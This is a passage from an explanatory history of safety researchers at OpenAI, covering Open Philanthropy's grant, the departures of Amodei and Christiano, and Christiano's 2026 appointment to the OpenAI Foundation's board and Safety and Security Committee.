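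Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano both advised it on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also said that its technical advisers' views were a large part of why it considered OpenAI and DeepMind the most suitable laboratories to work with. It did not say which advisers, so the disclosure does not show that Amodei or Christiano recommended their own employer. But outsiders still had good reason to want an independent assessment. OpenAI's staff had also reviewed the announcement before it was published.

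Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. That has proved hard to answer. One participant in a later online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, noted that it is difficult to establish what would have happened without a particular board member. Another description of the deal in that discussion suggests that Altman was happy to have Open Philanthropy involved but did not especially need its money. If so, the grant may have bought goodwill and access but gave Open Philanthropy little leverage.

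### The departures of Amodei and Christiano

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI announced that Amodei, by then its vice president of research, was leaving. He and a handful of colleagues planned a new project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. They founded Anthropic in 2021. The announcement was friendly and mentioned no dispute, but other accounts describe disagreements with OpenAI's leadership over safety and other priorities.

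His rise suggests that safety researchers could gain real authority at OpenAI. His departure suggests that he thought he could do more elsewhere, but it does not show that OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously. His next company, Anthropic, now sells models that compete with OpenAI's, so people who worried about a race in 2017 have another competitor to worry about. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company run by safety researchers may set a better example for the others.

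Christiano left at the start of 2021. In his *AMA* that April, he said he left mainly to return to theoretical work on alignment. He would probably have left earlier if Irving's departure had not put him in charge of the team. He also said it was not entirely a coincidence that he left around the same time as the others. Many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had gone, which made staying less worthwhile.

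He did not describe his departure as a protest, and still thought OpenAI was a good place for alignment research. He had stayed so long largely to help set up a team that would align the company's best models in practice. He thought such teams were valuable even if alignment proved very hard, because someone would have to test new ideas and apply them. The team continued under Leike after he left, and Ouyang, Wu and Lowe, who had worked on summarisation, stayed to produce InstructGPT. This is good evidence that the early team had built something lasting.

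In the same session, a reader asked Christiano to imagine that his work had turned out to be bad for the world and to explain why. He listed five possible reasons, roughly from most to least plausible. The first was that he might have crowded out better researchers. The third was that he might have helped irresponsible projects appear to be working on alignment. The last was that alignment research might significantly hasten dangerous AI, by making powerful systems usable or by giving developers more reason to build them.

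### Christiano's return in 2026

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and gained influence over several companies. In 2023, Patel introduced him in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* as the person laboratories and governments consulted about their safety plans. Christiano was also on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust at the time, which would eventually choose most of the company's board. He later worked on evaluating advanced models for the US government.

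In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, appointed him to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee. The committee oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI, including the business. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both the Foundation and the company, but the Foundation's announcement says he will only be a non-voting observer on the company's board.

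The position gives him formal authority over safety that he lacked as the head of a research team. His appointment also supports the old argument that safety researchers can earn a say in how a leading laboratory operates by doing technical work there, although this took nearly ten years. OpenAI appointed him even though he considered the risk of losing control of AI serious. But a company can also gain credibility by appointing a well-known critic, which is close to the third danger on his 2021 list. A better test will be whether the committee delays or changes a release when he thinks the safeguards are inadequate.

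The appointment also reduces the help Christiano can give the government. He remains an adviser at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he had worked on testing advanced models, but he will now take no part there in any matter involving OpenAI or in evaluating any company's models.
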